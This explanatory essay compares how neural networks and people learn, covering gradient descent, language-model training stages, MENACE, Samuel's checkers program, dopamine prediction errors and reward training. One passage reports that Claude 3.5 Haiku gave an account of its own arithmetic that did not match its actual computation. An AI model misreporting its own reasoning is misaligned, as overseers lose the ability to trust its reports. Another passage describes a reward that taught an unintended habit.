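# How neural network learning resembles human learning, and how it differs

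## What is being compared when a network is said to learn?

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, and the strengths of the connections between those units determine what it does. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts these strengths over many examples or many rounds of trial and error until the network's outputs improve. Engineers call this process learning, which invites a comparison with people. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have used networks as models of the mind and looked to the brain for ideas about how to build networks.

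Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces the idea to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts were trying to describe the human nervous system. They treated each nerve cell as a logic device that either turns on or stays off, and argued that a network of such cells could perform simple calculations. Engineers still call the units of a network "neurons", though the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, describes the biological inspiration as loose.

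Much of the current interest comes from language models, networks trained to predict text, which now hold conversations, write software and solve mathematical problems. It is hard to say whether these models learn as people do, because "learning" refers to several processes in the machine and several others in the person.

### One step of learning

Each unit in a network receives numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total on, usually after a simple transformation. A weight is the strength of one connection, roughly comparable to the strength of a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. The units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next. In a network for recognising images, the first layers may come to respond to edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. These responses develop as training adjusts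 the weights, without anyone programming them in.

The adjustment is simple enough to do by hand for a network with one unit and one weight. Let the prediction be w times x, where x is the input and w the weight. Suppose that x = 2, that w starts at 0.5 and that the correct answer, the target, is 3. The network predicts 1, which is too low. Training needs a single number for how wrong this is, called the loss, and a common choice is half the squared error:

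loss = ½ (wx − target)² = ½ (1 − 3)² = 2

The next thing to find out is how the loss would change if w changed slightly. That quantity is the gradient, and calculus gives it as the error times the input:

gradient = (wx − target) × x = (1 − 3) × 2 = −4

The minus sign means that raising w lowers the loss. Gradient descent therefore moves w a little way in the direction opposite to the gradient. With a step size of 0.1:

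new w = 0.5 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.9

The prediction is now 1.8 and the loss has fallen from 2 to 0.72. A second step takes w to 1.14 and the loss to about 0.26, and further steps bring w closer to 1.5, where the prediction is exactly right. Small steps matter because with a step size of 0.5, the first step would have taken w to 2.5, where the prediction is 5 and the loss is 2 again.

A large network does the same thing with billions of weights at once. This requires an efficient way to calculate each weight's contribution to the loss, which backpropagation provides by working from the output back towards the input.

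Psychologists arrived at almost the same rule by studying animals. In classical conditioning, a dog that hears a bell before each meal comes to expect food when it hears the bell. The Rescorla-Wagner model of 1972 describes how this expectation changes on each trial, by a fraction of the gap between the actual outcome and what the dog expected from all the cues together. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) quotes Robert Rescorla as saying that the rule for simple networks is "virtually identical" to his model. This likeness is about as exact as any in the whole comparison, but it is narrow, because the equation doesn't specify what changes inside the dog as its expectation grows.

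### How a language model learns

Developers publish little about how they build the most advanced models, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so a fully documented model is a better guide to the stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one such family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, with the data and code for every stage.

Training begins with pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The higher the probability it gave the token that actually came next, the lower the loss. The loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights, and the process repeats over a large body of text, up to 5.9 trillion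 tokens for Olmo 3.

Two shorter rounds of the same exercise followed. The first, which developers call midtraining, used 100 billion tokens of selected material strong in mathematics, code and question answering, and the second used long documents. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the purpose of midtraining is to prepare a model for later training by reward, not to teach it new knowledge. That is not entirely true of Olmo 3, whose midtraining also targeted general knowledge. As evidence that preparation matters, the guide cites an experiment in which the same recipe for training by reward greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen, whose midtraining was rich in reasoning, but failed entirely on Llama, which had lacked such material.

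After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore train it on demonstrations, which pair a request with a good answer, in a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives formulas showing that the network still learns to predict the next token, but only the answer's tokens count towards the loss. Olmo 3's developers added a round of training on pairs of better and worse answers.

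Reinforcement learning differs more sharply from the earlier training. The model produces its own answers and is given a score, or reward, for each, but it is not shown what it should have written. The reward may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program runs. Training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely.

For the larger Olmo 3 model, pretraining and its two extensions took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors. The later stages took about nine days, including repeated runs with different settings. Developers can choose the order of the stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of models whose developers returned to supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, to close gaps that their tests had found. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a different arrangement, in which developers trained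 separate expert models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained a single model to match the experts' outputs. The single model resembles a pupil with several specialist teachers, except that these teachers provide a probability for every possible next token, which no human teacher could do.

After training, a model's weights stay fixed, but the model can still adapt to its current input. If a user defines an invented word or gives a few examples of a task, the model's answers change accordingly. A model can also adapt to its own output. Lombrozo (2024), in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, describes how GPT-4 first answered that 420 is not 60% of 700, then wrote out the multiplication and reversed its answer, without any change to its weights. Rothschild insists on separating the slow adjustment of weights in training from this fast processing in use,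 and many disputes about whether models "learn" come from confusing the two.

### The kinds of human learning

Human learning is at least as varied. At the smallest scale, synapses strengthen or weaken with the activity of the cells they connect, and lasting memories depend at least in part on these changes. The obvious counterpart in a network is the adjustment of weights. People also form habits when an action repeatedly leads to something good, until the situation alone triggers the action. Psychologists call learning from such consequences operant conditioning, and the field of reinforcement learning took some of its ideas from their research.

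People also learn by observation, from what they see and what others tell them. Pretraining looks similar, in that the material itself supplies the correction and no teacher marks the answers. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, rejects the parallel. "Supervised learning is not something that happens in nature," he said in 2025, arguing that animals do not receive examples with the right answers attached. Rothschild agrees that animals are not given ready-made answers, but replies that experience can supply the answers, since each moment shows whether the prediction made just before it was right. Some neuroscientists hold that the brain learns in this way, but their theory is disputed, so the reply shows only that the parallel is possible.

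Instruction does not closely match any stage of training. A teacher can state a rule, such as how to add fractions, and a pupil may apply it minutes later. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on large numbers of sample answers, although it sounds like schooling. Instruction is more like a user writing a rule into the model's input, which takes effect at once without changing the weights.

Deliberate practice, a term associated with the psychologist Anders Ericsson, means working repeatedly on a particular weakness with feedback on each attempt. Reinforcement learning on mathematical problems also involves repetition and feedback. But developers generally choose what the model practises, as the K2-Horizon team did when it looked for gaps and then trained on them. A violinist may have a coach who chooses for her, but she can also notice for herself which bar she keeps getting wrong.

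The last kind, explicit reasoning, needs no new information from outside. A well-known study found that good students spent more time than poor ones explaining the material to themselves. That may only show that good students like explaining. But in later experiments that Lombrozo describes, learners who were asked to explain learned more than others, especially on problems that went beyond the material. Language models likewise often do better when they write out intermediate steps. Lombrozo thinks both cases raise the puzzle of how thinking can add to knowledge, but she expects the underlying mechanisms to differ. A student may remember the insight next week, whereas a model keeps it beyond the current input only if the text is stored or included in later training.

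### Three levels at which learners can match

These pairings mix different sorts of likeness. Synaptic change is a physical process, habit is a pattern of behaviour, and instruction is an arrangement between people. The three levels David Marr described in *Vision* (1982) help to keep them apart. He argued that understanding a system that processes information requires understanding it at all three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

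The top level, which Marr called computational, concerns what problem the system solves and why that is the right problem. The cash register adds prices, and addition is the right operation because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for them in two piles leaves the total unchanged, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr points out that these conditions define addition, whatever numerals the register uses.

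The middle, or algorithmic, level covers the procedure and how the system represents its inputs and outputs. A register usually works with decimal digits, adds the rightmost column first and carries a one when the sum exceeds nine. The implementation level covers the physical machinery, which in an electronic register means wires and transistors. Marr observed that a child adding on paper may follow the same procedure as the register, but with entirely different machinery.

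Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 without writing out the steps. The researchers found that one path estimated the total while another, working in parallel, calculated the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one.

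The child and the model both learned to solve the same problem, but they follow different procedures. At the algorithmic level, the child is closer to the cash register, which never learned anything, than to the model. Anyone relying on the model's own account of its method would have missed this. The finding has limits. Anthropic says its technique captures only a fraction of the model's computation and may introduce artefacts, and people adding in their heads do not always carry digits. Still, it shows that one can infer little about a procedure from a correct answer, even when a familiar explanation comes with it.

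Saying that a network "learns like a person" may therefore mean that the two face the same problem, follow the same procedure or use similar machinery. It may also refer to either the process of learning or the skill that results. The addition experiment, for example, examined a finished skill and does not show how either learner acquired it. A network may resemble a person in one of these ways but not another, so each claim needs its own evidence.

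A claim about the problem that networks and people solve requires comparing their goals and experience. The network's goal is easier to identify because its developers chose the loss, whereas researchers have to infer what human learning is for. Rothschild places his own argument at this level. He concedes that networks train on far more data than any person meets, use algorithms with no known biological implementation and fail in ways that people do not. He asks what would follow about human learning if networks were nevertheless a useful model of it. Citing him as showing that brains work like networks attributes to him a claim at a level he deliberately avoids.

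Mistakes are often more informative than successes about the procedure a system uses because, as Marr noted, different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in writing. The scores come from a model several generations old, but the pattern suggests that it was not counting one by one, since that procedure would not favour round numbers. In contrast, GPT-4's estimates of the probabilities of related events broke the laws of probability in much the same systematic way as people's do. This makes a shared procedure somewhat more plausible, though a network trained on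 human writing might also have picked up the bias from the text.

Claims about how the brain learns need measurements of the brain. If the brain learned by optimisation, as networks do, its activity ought to change during learning in a mathematically prescribed way. In a 2021 Carnegie Mellon University article, *Does the brain learn in the same way that machines learn?*, Vaccar summarises three findings that this view does not readily explain: the variability of neural activity is inflexible during learning, several learning processes operate at once even in simple tasks, and some large changes in activity are not specific to the task. Aaron Batista, one of the researchers, added that an artificial system usually does just one thing while the brain does many. Language models have since weakened that contrast, but their versatility does not explain the three findings about the brain.

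## How does a system that learns differ from conventional software?

Most software does not learn. A programmer works out how to do a task and writes down the steps, and the computer carries them out. Noughts and crosses is a useful example of what changes when a program learns a task through training instead, because the game is small enough for a reader to follow every move.

### One game, written and learned

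A conventional program for noughts and crosses can be an ordered list of rules. If the program has two marks in a line and the third square is empty, it takes that square. Otherwise, if its opponent threatens to complete a line, it blocks. Otherwise it takes the centre, and so on, with extra rules for forks, which are moves that threaten two lines at once. The program plays as well in its first game as in its thousandth. If the programmer puts the blocking rule above the winning rule, the program will sometimes block when it could have won, but swapping the two rules fixes this in every position.

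In 1961 Donald Michie, a biologist at the University of Edinburgh, described a machine that contains no such rules. He called it MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine, and made it from matchboxes and coloured beads, so readers could experiment with a learning machine without buying a computer (Gardner, 1991). In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, Michie (1963) counted 287 positions that the opening player can meet, treating rotations and reflections as the same, and gave each its own box. Each colour of bead stands for a move. To choose a move, the operator finds the box for the current position, shakes it, tilts it forward, and plays the move that matches the first bead to reach the front.

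After the game, the operator changes the contents of every box used. If the machine won, the operator puts the chosen bead back with three more of the same colour. After a draw, the operator puts it back with one more, and after a loss, leaves it out. The opening box starts with four beads each for centre, corner and edge, which are the only distinct first moves because all corners are equivalent and so are all edges. The machine therefore plays the centre with probability 4/12, or 1/3. If it plays the centre and wins, the box holds 7 centre beads and the probability rises to 7/15.

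Boxes for later moves start with fewer beads: three of each colour for the machine's second move, two for its third and one for its fourth. The same bonus or penalty therefore has a larger effect on them, as these figures show for a box with three possible moves.

| Result of the game | Chance of repeating the opening move | Chance of repeating the fourth move |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 4/12 (33%) | 1/3 (33%) |
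| After a win | 7/15 (47%) | 4/6 (67%) |
| After a draw | 5/13 (38%) | 2/4 (50%) |
| After a loss | 3/11 (27%) | 0/2 (0%) |

Michie reasoned that more recent choices were probably more responsible for the outcome. This is a rough answer to the problem of credit assignment, which is to work out which earlier actions, or which connections in a network, contributed to a good or bad result.

The number of starting beads works much like the step size in gradient descent. Some people who rebuild the machine put eight beads of each colour in the opening box, so a win raises the chance of the centre only to 11/27, or 41%. Large steps can make learning worse. When Michie simulated trial-and-error learning on a computer, with somewhat different reward rules, a learner facing random opponents never became infallible. He blamed reinforcements so strong that the machine "jumped to premature conclusions".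 Two learners playing each other did better, and both were close to expert play after a few hundred games.

### From the child machine to Software 2.0

The idea of teaching a machine is older than MENACE. Alan Turing (1950) guessed that a computer would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a person in written conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate would need about fifty years to write a billion. As a faster method, he suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it.

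Turing had already tried rewards and punishments on a simple machine of this kind and had taught it a few things, though by a method he thought too unorthodox to count as a success. He also saw that such signals carry little information. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take a great many blows to find it. He therefore proposed using rewards and punishments to teach the machine to obey orders in some language, so that people could then do much of the teaching by giving it orders. Developers now train language models to follow instructions, partly by reward, which somewhat resembles this plan.

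Turing expected a learning machine's teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside it, but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer tries to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment.

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), by the IBM researcher Arthur Samuel, describes a program that learned to play checkers. The program looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it reached using a weighted sum of terms, each measuring some feature of the board. Samuel supplied a list of 38 terms, and the program selected 16 at a time and adjusted their weights. It compared its score for a position with the score it obtained after looking further ahead, then changed the weights to reduce the difference.

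Samuel's checkers program played extremely poorly in the first seven games of one test. By the end of 28 games, it was approaching the level of what his opponents called a better-than-average player. Samuel concluded that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of playing time, to beat the person who had programmed it. This bears on the old objection that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do, which Turing traced to Ada Lovelace's 1842 remarks on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine. Samuel ordered the program to learn, and it learned to play better than he knew how to order it to play.

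In a follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported that the program had improved greatly but still could not outplay checkers masters. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, his work nevertheless gave the false impression that checkers was a solved game, and researchers largely ignored it for over 25 years.

Samuel's program was not a neural network. He thought networks might one day lead to general-purpose learning machines, but the ones people could build at the time were far too small. His general method still applies to them. As *Arthur Samuel and the ‘Frontier of Automation’* (2021) recounts, he wrote in 1962 that a machine would learn from experience if it had an automatic test of how well its current weights performed and a mechanism for changing them to improve performance. The loss is one such test,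 and gradient descent is one such mechanism.

By 2017, large neural networks had overtaken hand-written programs at recognising images and speech and at playing Go. Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at the carmaker Tesla, argued in *Software 2.0* that this amounted to a new way of programming. In conventional software, which he called Software 1.0, a person writes explicit instructions. In Software 2.0, the developer sets a goal, such as matching a set of labelled examples, and outlines the structure of a network. Training then searches for weights that achieve the goal, so the dataset takes the place of source code. Karpathy expected this approach to prevail wherever collecting examples of good behaviour is easier than writing out how to produce it.

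### What changes when behaviour is trained

The developer of a trained system writes a specification, but most of it describes the desired results. Michie decided what a win, a draw and a loss were worth. Samuel fixed one term by hand so that having more pieces than the opponent always counted as good. He noted that if the sign of that term had been reversed, the program would have learned to get better at give-away checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces. For a language model, the specification includes the loss, the training text, the demonstrations and the graders, which are programs or other models that score its answers. A fault in any of these can teach the model the wrong behaviour even when the training code runs as intended.

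A written program's behaviour is set out in its instructions, whereas MENACE's depends on its beads, so two copies with the same boxes but different beads will play differently. In a neural network, the weights serve the same purpose as the beads. The code that runs the network mostly repeats a few arithmetic operations, and someone who reads it learns almost nothing about what the network can do.

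Each bead in MENACE's matchboxes affects a single position, so what MENACE learns in one box neither helps nor harms it in another. In a neural network, however, a weight affects the responses to many different inputs. This sharing can help a network handle inputs it was not trained on, but it also means that training on one kind of case can change the answers to others.

Developers also repair faults differently in a system that learns. If MENACE fails to block a line, there is no blocking rule to correct. The operator can play more games until defeats remove the beads for that move, or can take them out by hand. Editing by hand is seldom practical in a network with billions of shared weights, so developers usually change the training. Karpathy describes teams that deal with a network's failures on rare cases by adding more labelled examples of those cases. Samuel found that bad play by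 an opponent often misled his program, so he made its corrections smaller when a position turned out better than its score had suggested. After either kind of change, the developer has to train the system again to find out whether the repair worked.

A learning system can also fail when all its parts are working. Chalkdust's *Menace*, a magazine article about the matchbox machine, describes training it against a conventional program that plays perfectly, so the machine could only draw or lose. It lost so often that some boxes ran out of beads, at which point the machine "resigns". With Michie's twelve beads in the opening box, twelve defeats in a row from a fresh start would leave it unable to begin a game. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, which come from a mechanical or electrical fault, from errors of conclusion, in which a working machine produces a false answer. Most mistakes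 by neural networks are errors of conclusion, because the network reaches the wrong answer through correct arithmetic.

How thoroughly a system can be tested depends as much on the size of the task as on whether anyone wrote the rules. A patient person could check every position in noughts and crosses, for a written program or for MENACE. Nobody can do this for checkers, where Samuel estimated that a complete exploration would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves. But with written code, a programmer can sometimes reason about cases that nobody has run, because a rule such as "block any line of two" covers all of them. The developer of a network can usually judge it only from a sample of its behaviour. Karpathy expected developers in many fields to face a choice between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't. He also warned that networks can "silently fail",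 for instance by picking up biases in their training data.

Explaining a trained system's output involves two separate questions, namely what in its present state produces the output and how it came to be in that state. Counting the beads in MENACE's opening matchbox shows why it tends to open in the centre, but not how the beads got there. Seven centre beads could be the result of one win or three draws, and nothing in the box shows which. A complete description of a trained system's present state may therefore not be enough to recover the causes that produced it.

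Even a network's present state is hard to explain, and Anthropic's study of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku explained it only in part. A network's history can sometimes be explained better, because developers can keep records of training.

### Tracing a habit to its cause

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of such a search. After the company released its model GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. Staff examined its verbal habits and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not look alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4 both words became much more common, and the researchers noticed that they clustered in conversations where the user had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the model. That setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins.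 If each mention came in a separate response, a Nerdy response was on average almost 80 times as likely as any other to mention a goblin.

The instructions for the Nerdy personality called for playful language, which explained part of the pattern. To look for a cause in training, the researchers took answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured answers containing these words in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

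Developers had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as mentions rose under those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. Shared weights make this kind of spread possible, whereas separate matchboxes would prevent it. OpenAI also found many examples containing the two words in the demonstrations used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which training rewards a habit, the model produces it more often, and developers reuse the model's answers as training material. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

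OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too. Developers added a written instruction to suppress the habit in Codex, the company's programming assistant.

The case shows that developers can sometimes trace a habit to a particular reward, but that doing so can take months even when the symptom is a single word that a computer can count. In conventional software, searching the source code for "goblin" would probably have found the responsible line in minutes. A subtler fault, such as a tendency to agree with users too readily, would be harder to measure and so harder to trace. The evidence comes from OpenAI itself and is largely correlational, since the company does not report retraining the same model with only that reward removed. The explanation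 also covers only a tendency across many answers and doesn't show how the weights produced a goblin in any particular one.

### Where the contrast weakens

Every trained system depends on conventional software. Programmers write the code that calculates the gradients, many of the graders, the filters for the data and the tools that a finished model uses. Ordinary mistakes in this code can look like failures of learning. An early version of Samuel's program stored the score it had used to choose a move, when it should have recalculated the score after the weights changed. Samuel remarks that this may seem trivial, but neglecting it made the learning process oscillate.

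The Codex repair mixed the two kinds of software in another way. In *Karpathy*, Trencseni (2025) summarises a talk in which Karpathy added Software 3.0, where a developer programs a language model in plain English and the prompt serves as the source code. An instruction to avoid goblins fits that description. It is explicit and easy to find, and OpenAI published a short command that lets users remove it. But whether the model follows the instruction still depends on trained weights.

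Conventional programs are not fully predictable either, even to the people who write them. Turing said that machines took him by surprise "with great frequency", and he thought it was a mistake to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. He had put a small program, using only 1,000 units of storage, on a computer in Manchester. It took any sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the next one.

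Turing's challenge was to an observer who saw only the program's replies. Someone with the program's text could have worked out any reply by hand, and in principle a person with all of a network's weights and unlimited patience could do the same for its outputs. The difference is that a written program usually comes with a shorter account of how it works. To write it, its author had to divide the task into named parts, which another programmer can use to follow it. Training does not require such an account, so researchers who want one have to construct it afterwards. This advantage is a matter of degree, because large old programs can lose it when their authors leave and nobody remembers why a rule is there.

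Nobody sets the individual weights of a neural network, but engineers choose its structure, the loss, the mixture of training text, the rewards and the order of the training stages. AI developers often say that neural networks are "grown, not built", which is true of the weights but understates how much engineers choose.

The older systems had even more built into them. Before MENACE played a game, Michie worked out the positions, merged the mirror images and supplied beads only for legal moves. Samuel tried and failed to score positions without using the usual concepts of checkers. He also found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own scoring terms, so much of the knowledge of checkers in it came from him. Modern networks form many of their own features from data, so developers supply less of the knowledge directly, but they still control the conditions of training.

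Developers have much more control over a learning system than a schoolteacher has over a pupil. Samuel could switch off learning while he tested his program, and return it to an earlier state if training went wrong. OpenAI could compare many answers its model had given to the same task. A teacher cannot restore a pupil to last week's state of mind, or have the pupil attempt an exercise hundreds of times without remembering the earlier attempts.

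## Do machines and brains learn from reward in the same way?

MENACE's operator assigned credit only after a game ended, whereas Samuel's checkers program corrected its scores during play. Reinforcement learning still uses both methods. Animal experiments suggest that brains use something close to Samuel's method, but developers of language models mostly use one closer to MENACE's.

### How credit moves backwards

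In reinforcement learning, a learner moves through a series of situations, called states, and chooses an action in each according to a rule called its policy. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, describe the aim as finding a policy that brings in as much reward as possible, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. The return from any moment is the sum of the rewards that follow, each multiplied by the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes two steps later adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to the return.

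A value function estimates the return to expect from each state. A learner could build one by waiting until the end of every attempt and averaging the returns. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, instead corrects each estimate using the next one:

error = reward + discount factor × value of the next state − value of the present state

The learner multiplies this error by a step size and adds the result to the value of the current state. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) explain in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* that the method extends the Rescorla-Wagner rule from whole trials to events in real time.

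Suppose a corridor has three rooms, A, B and C. A learner walks through them in order and receives a reward of 1 on leaving C. The step size is 0.5, there is no discount, and all three values start at 0. On the first pass, leaving A or B produces no error, because neither room gives a reward and the next room still has a value of 0. Leaving C gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so C's value rises to 0.5. On the second pass, leaving B gives an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so B's value rises to 0.25. A's value first changes on the third pass.

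| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one pass | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After two passes | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After three passes | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The learner never receives a reward for leaving A or B, but both gain value because they lead to a later reward. With more passes, all three values approach 1 and the errors shrink towards 0.

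When a fully trained learner is put in A without warning, its expected return jumps from 0 to 1, which is an error of +1. The reward at the end of the corridor then causes no error, because the learner already expected it. If the reward doesn't come, the error on leaving C is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

### What dopamine neurons signal

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported the same pattern in macaque monkeys. They compared the temporal-difference error with the activity of midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that influences how other neurons respond and how their connections change. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, 55% to 80% of the dopamine neurons in those experiments fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward. They did not react to a reward that the monkey fully expected, and they fired less when an expected reward did not arrive.

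*Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a more demanding test, in which monkeys did a task with several steps and reward became more likely towards the end. The discounted sum of future rewards was therefore highest in the middle. The responses of the dopamine neurons closely followed the rise and fall of the error that the temporal-difference rule predicts.

Recordings like these can't show that dopamine causes learning. To test whether it does, researchers used blocking, an effect Leon Kamin had discovered in rats. If a rat has already learned that one cue predicts an outcome, it learns little about a second cue that appears alongside the first. The Rescorla-Wagner model explains why. If the first cue predicts an outcome of 1 and the second predicts 0, the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so there is nothing to learn from. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to make rats'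 dopamine neurons fire when the expected reward arrived, as they would for a surprising one. The rats then learned about the second cue. Other researchers later found that briefly silencing dopamine neurons had the effect of a disappointing outcome.

An idea from machine learning has since helped to explain why dopamine neurons don't all respond alike. A learner that stores only the average reward cannot distinguish a certain reward of 5 from an even chance of 0 or 10, since both average 5. It can tell them apart if it keeps several estimates that differ in how strongly they react to good and bad surprises. In the gamble, an estimate that moves three times as far after a good surprise as after a bad one of the same size settles around 7.5, and an estimate with the opposite bias settles around 2.5. With a certain reward, both settle at 5. Will Dabney and colleagues looked for such differences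 in recordings from mice, and reported in 2020 that individual dopamine neurons switched from a negative to a positive response at different reward sizes. Together the neurons could represent the range of possible rewards as well as the average.

Neurons also appear to use different discount factors. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* gives two monkey neurons as examples. One best fitted a discount factor of 0.66 and the other a factor of 0, which counts only the immediate reward. In rats, *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* found that dopamine signals in different parts of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives much of this dopamine, reflected errors over different spans of time. In 2025, Paul Masset and colleagues reported similar variety among individual dopamine neurons in mice. An animal could use this variety to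 separate the size of a reward from its delay. At a discount factor of 0.9, an immediate reward of 0.81 has the same value as a reward of 1 two steps away. At a factor of 0.5, the immediate reward is still worth 0.81, but the delayed one is worth only 0.25.

Some dopamine signals may be unrelated to reward. Also in 2025, Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues described a dopamine signal in the rear part of the mouse striatum, which they called an action prediction error. It reflected the difference between what the mouse did and what it usually did in that situation, whether or not a reward followed. Such a signal would strengthen any action the animal often repeats, which could help explain how habits form. Learning from it resembles training a network to predict its own past actions more than training it by reward.

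### Looking back from an outcome to its cause

Researchers can adjust the temporal-difference rule to fit many results that seem to contradict it. For example, dopamine in part of the striatum gradually rises as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although the simple rule predicts no error there. The adjusted rule can explain this rise if value increases ever more steeply as the reward gets closer. It is harder to explain why dopamine also contributes to learning about neutral events without a reward. Dudhabhate and Costa regard such findings as a fundamental challenge to the view that dopamine signals only errors in value.

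Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed a more radical alternative in 2022. As *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* summarises it, dopamine signals that one event may be a cause of another, instead of signalling a prediction error. In their account, an animal that receives something important searches its memory for what came before, whereas the temporal-difference rule works forwards from each state to what it predicts.

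The two directions can give very different numbers. Suppose a mouse hears a tone ten times in a day and gets sugar water after each one, but also gets sugar water 90 times without the tone. The forward figure is 100%, because sugar water follows every tone. The backward figure is 10%, because only 10 of the 100 rewards came after a tone. The mouse could still work out the forward figure from the backward one using Bayes' rule, by multiplying 10% by the number of rewards and dividing by the number of tones: 0.1 × 100 / 10 = 1, or 100%. Working backwards is attractive because the mouse only has to search its memory when something important happens, and need not make a forecast from every sight and sound.

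*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* presents evidence for this account. The amount that animals learned from each reward was proportional to the time between rewards, so they learned about ten times as much from each reward when rewards were ten times as far apart. Total learning time stayed the same even when the number of experiences varied 20-fold. In contrast, the learner in the corridor has the same values after three passes whether the passes are a minute or an hour apart. The paper derives the relationship between interval and learning from Bayes' rule, whereas making the corridor learner's step size grow with the interval would add that relationship by hand.

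To distinguish between the theories, Qian and colleagues weakened the link between a cue and its reward by giving extra rewards, either unannounced or after a different cue. Both kinds reduce the share of rewards that follow the original cue, so an animal that learns only by looking back from rewards to cues should respond to both alike. Unannounced rewards weakened the link more, which Qian and colleagues took as evidence for forward prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the animals may have treated the two cues as partly the same, so that rewards after the second cue still helped maintain the first cue's link to reward. This would reconcile the result with the backward-looking theory, but it adds an assumption that needs its own test.

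There is also evidence that the brain has the circuitry for forward learning. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* describes a circuit connecting the striatum and dopamine neurons that computes something like the temporal-difference error by comparing estimates of value from one moment to the next. A brain with this circuit could still learn in other ways. Dudhabhate and Costa point out that dopamine's frequent response to surprising rewards is among the best-replicated findings in neuroscience, but they expect the temporal-difference theory built on it to change greatly or disappear. Most of this work studies animals learning simple associations, which is very different from a person learning algebra.

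### How language models learn from reward

Language models now learn to reason largely through rewards from automatic checks, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls the dominant approach for reasoning models. The best-known documented example is R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The developers started from a pretrained model and skipped the usual training on human demonstrations because they suspected it would limit what the model tried.

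For each question, the model wrote 16 separate attempts. A program gave each attempt 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, with a further reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Training then compared each attempt with the other 15:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of the 16 attempts are correct, the average reward, ignoring the reward for format, is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is about +3.87, so a rare success has more effect. Gradient descent then makes every token in a successful attempt more likely and every token in a failed one less likely, in proportion to the advantage. This is a form of policy-gradient training,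 since it changes the policy directly. DeepSeek also limited how much a single update could change a token's probability, and penalised the model for moving too far from an earlier copy of itself.

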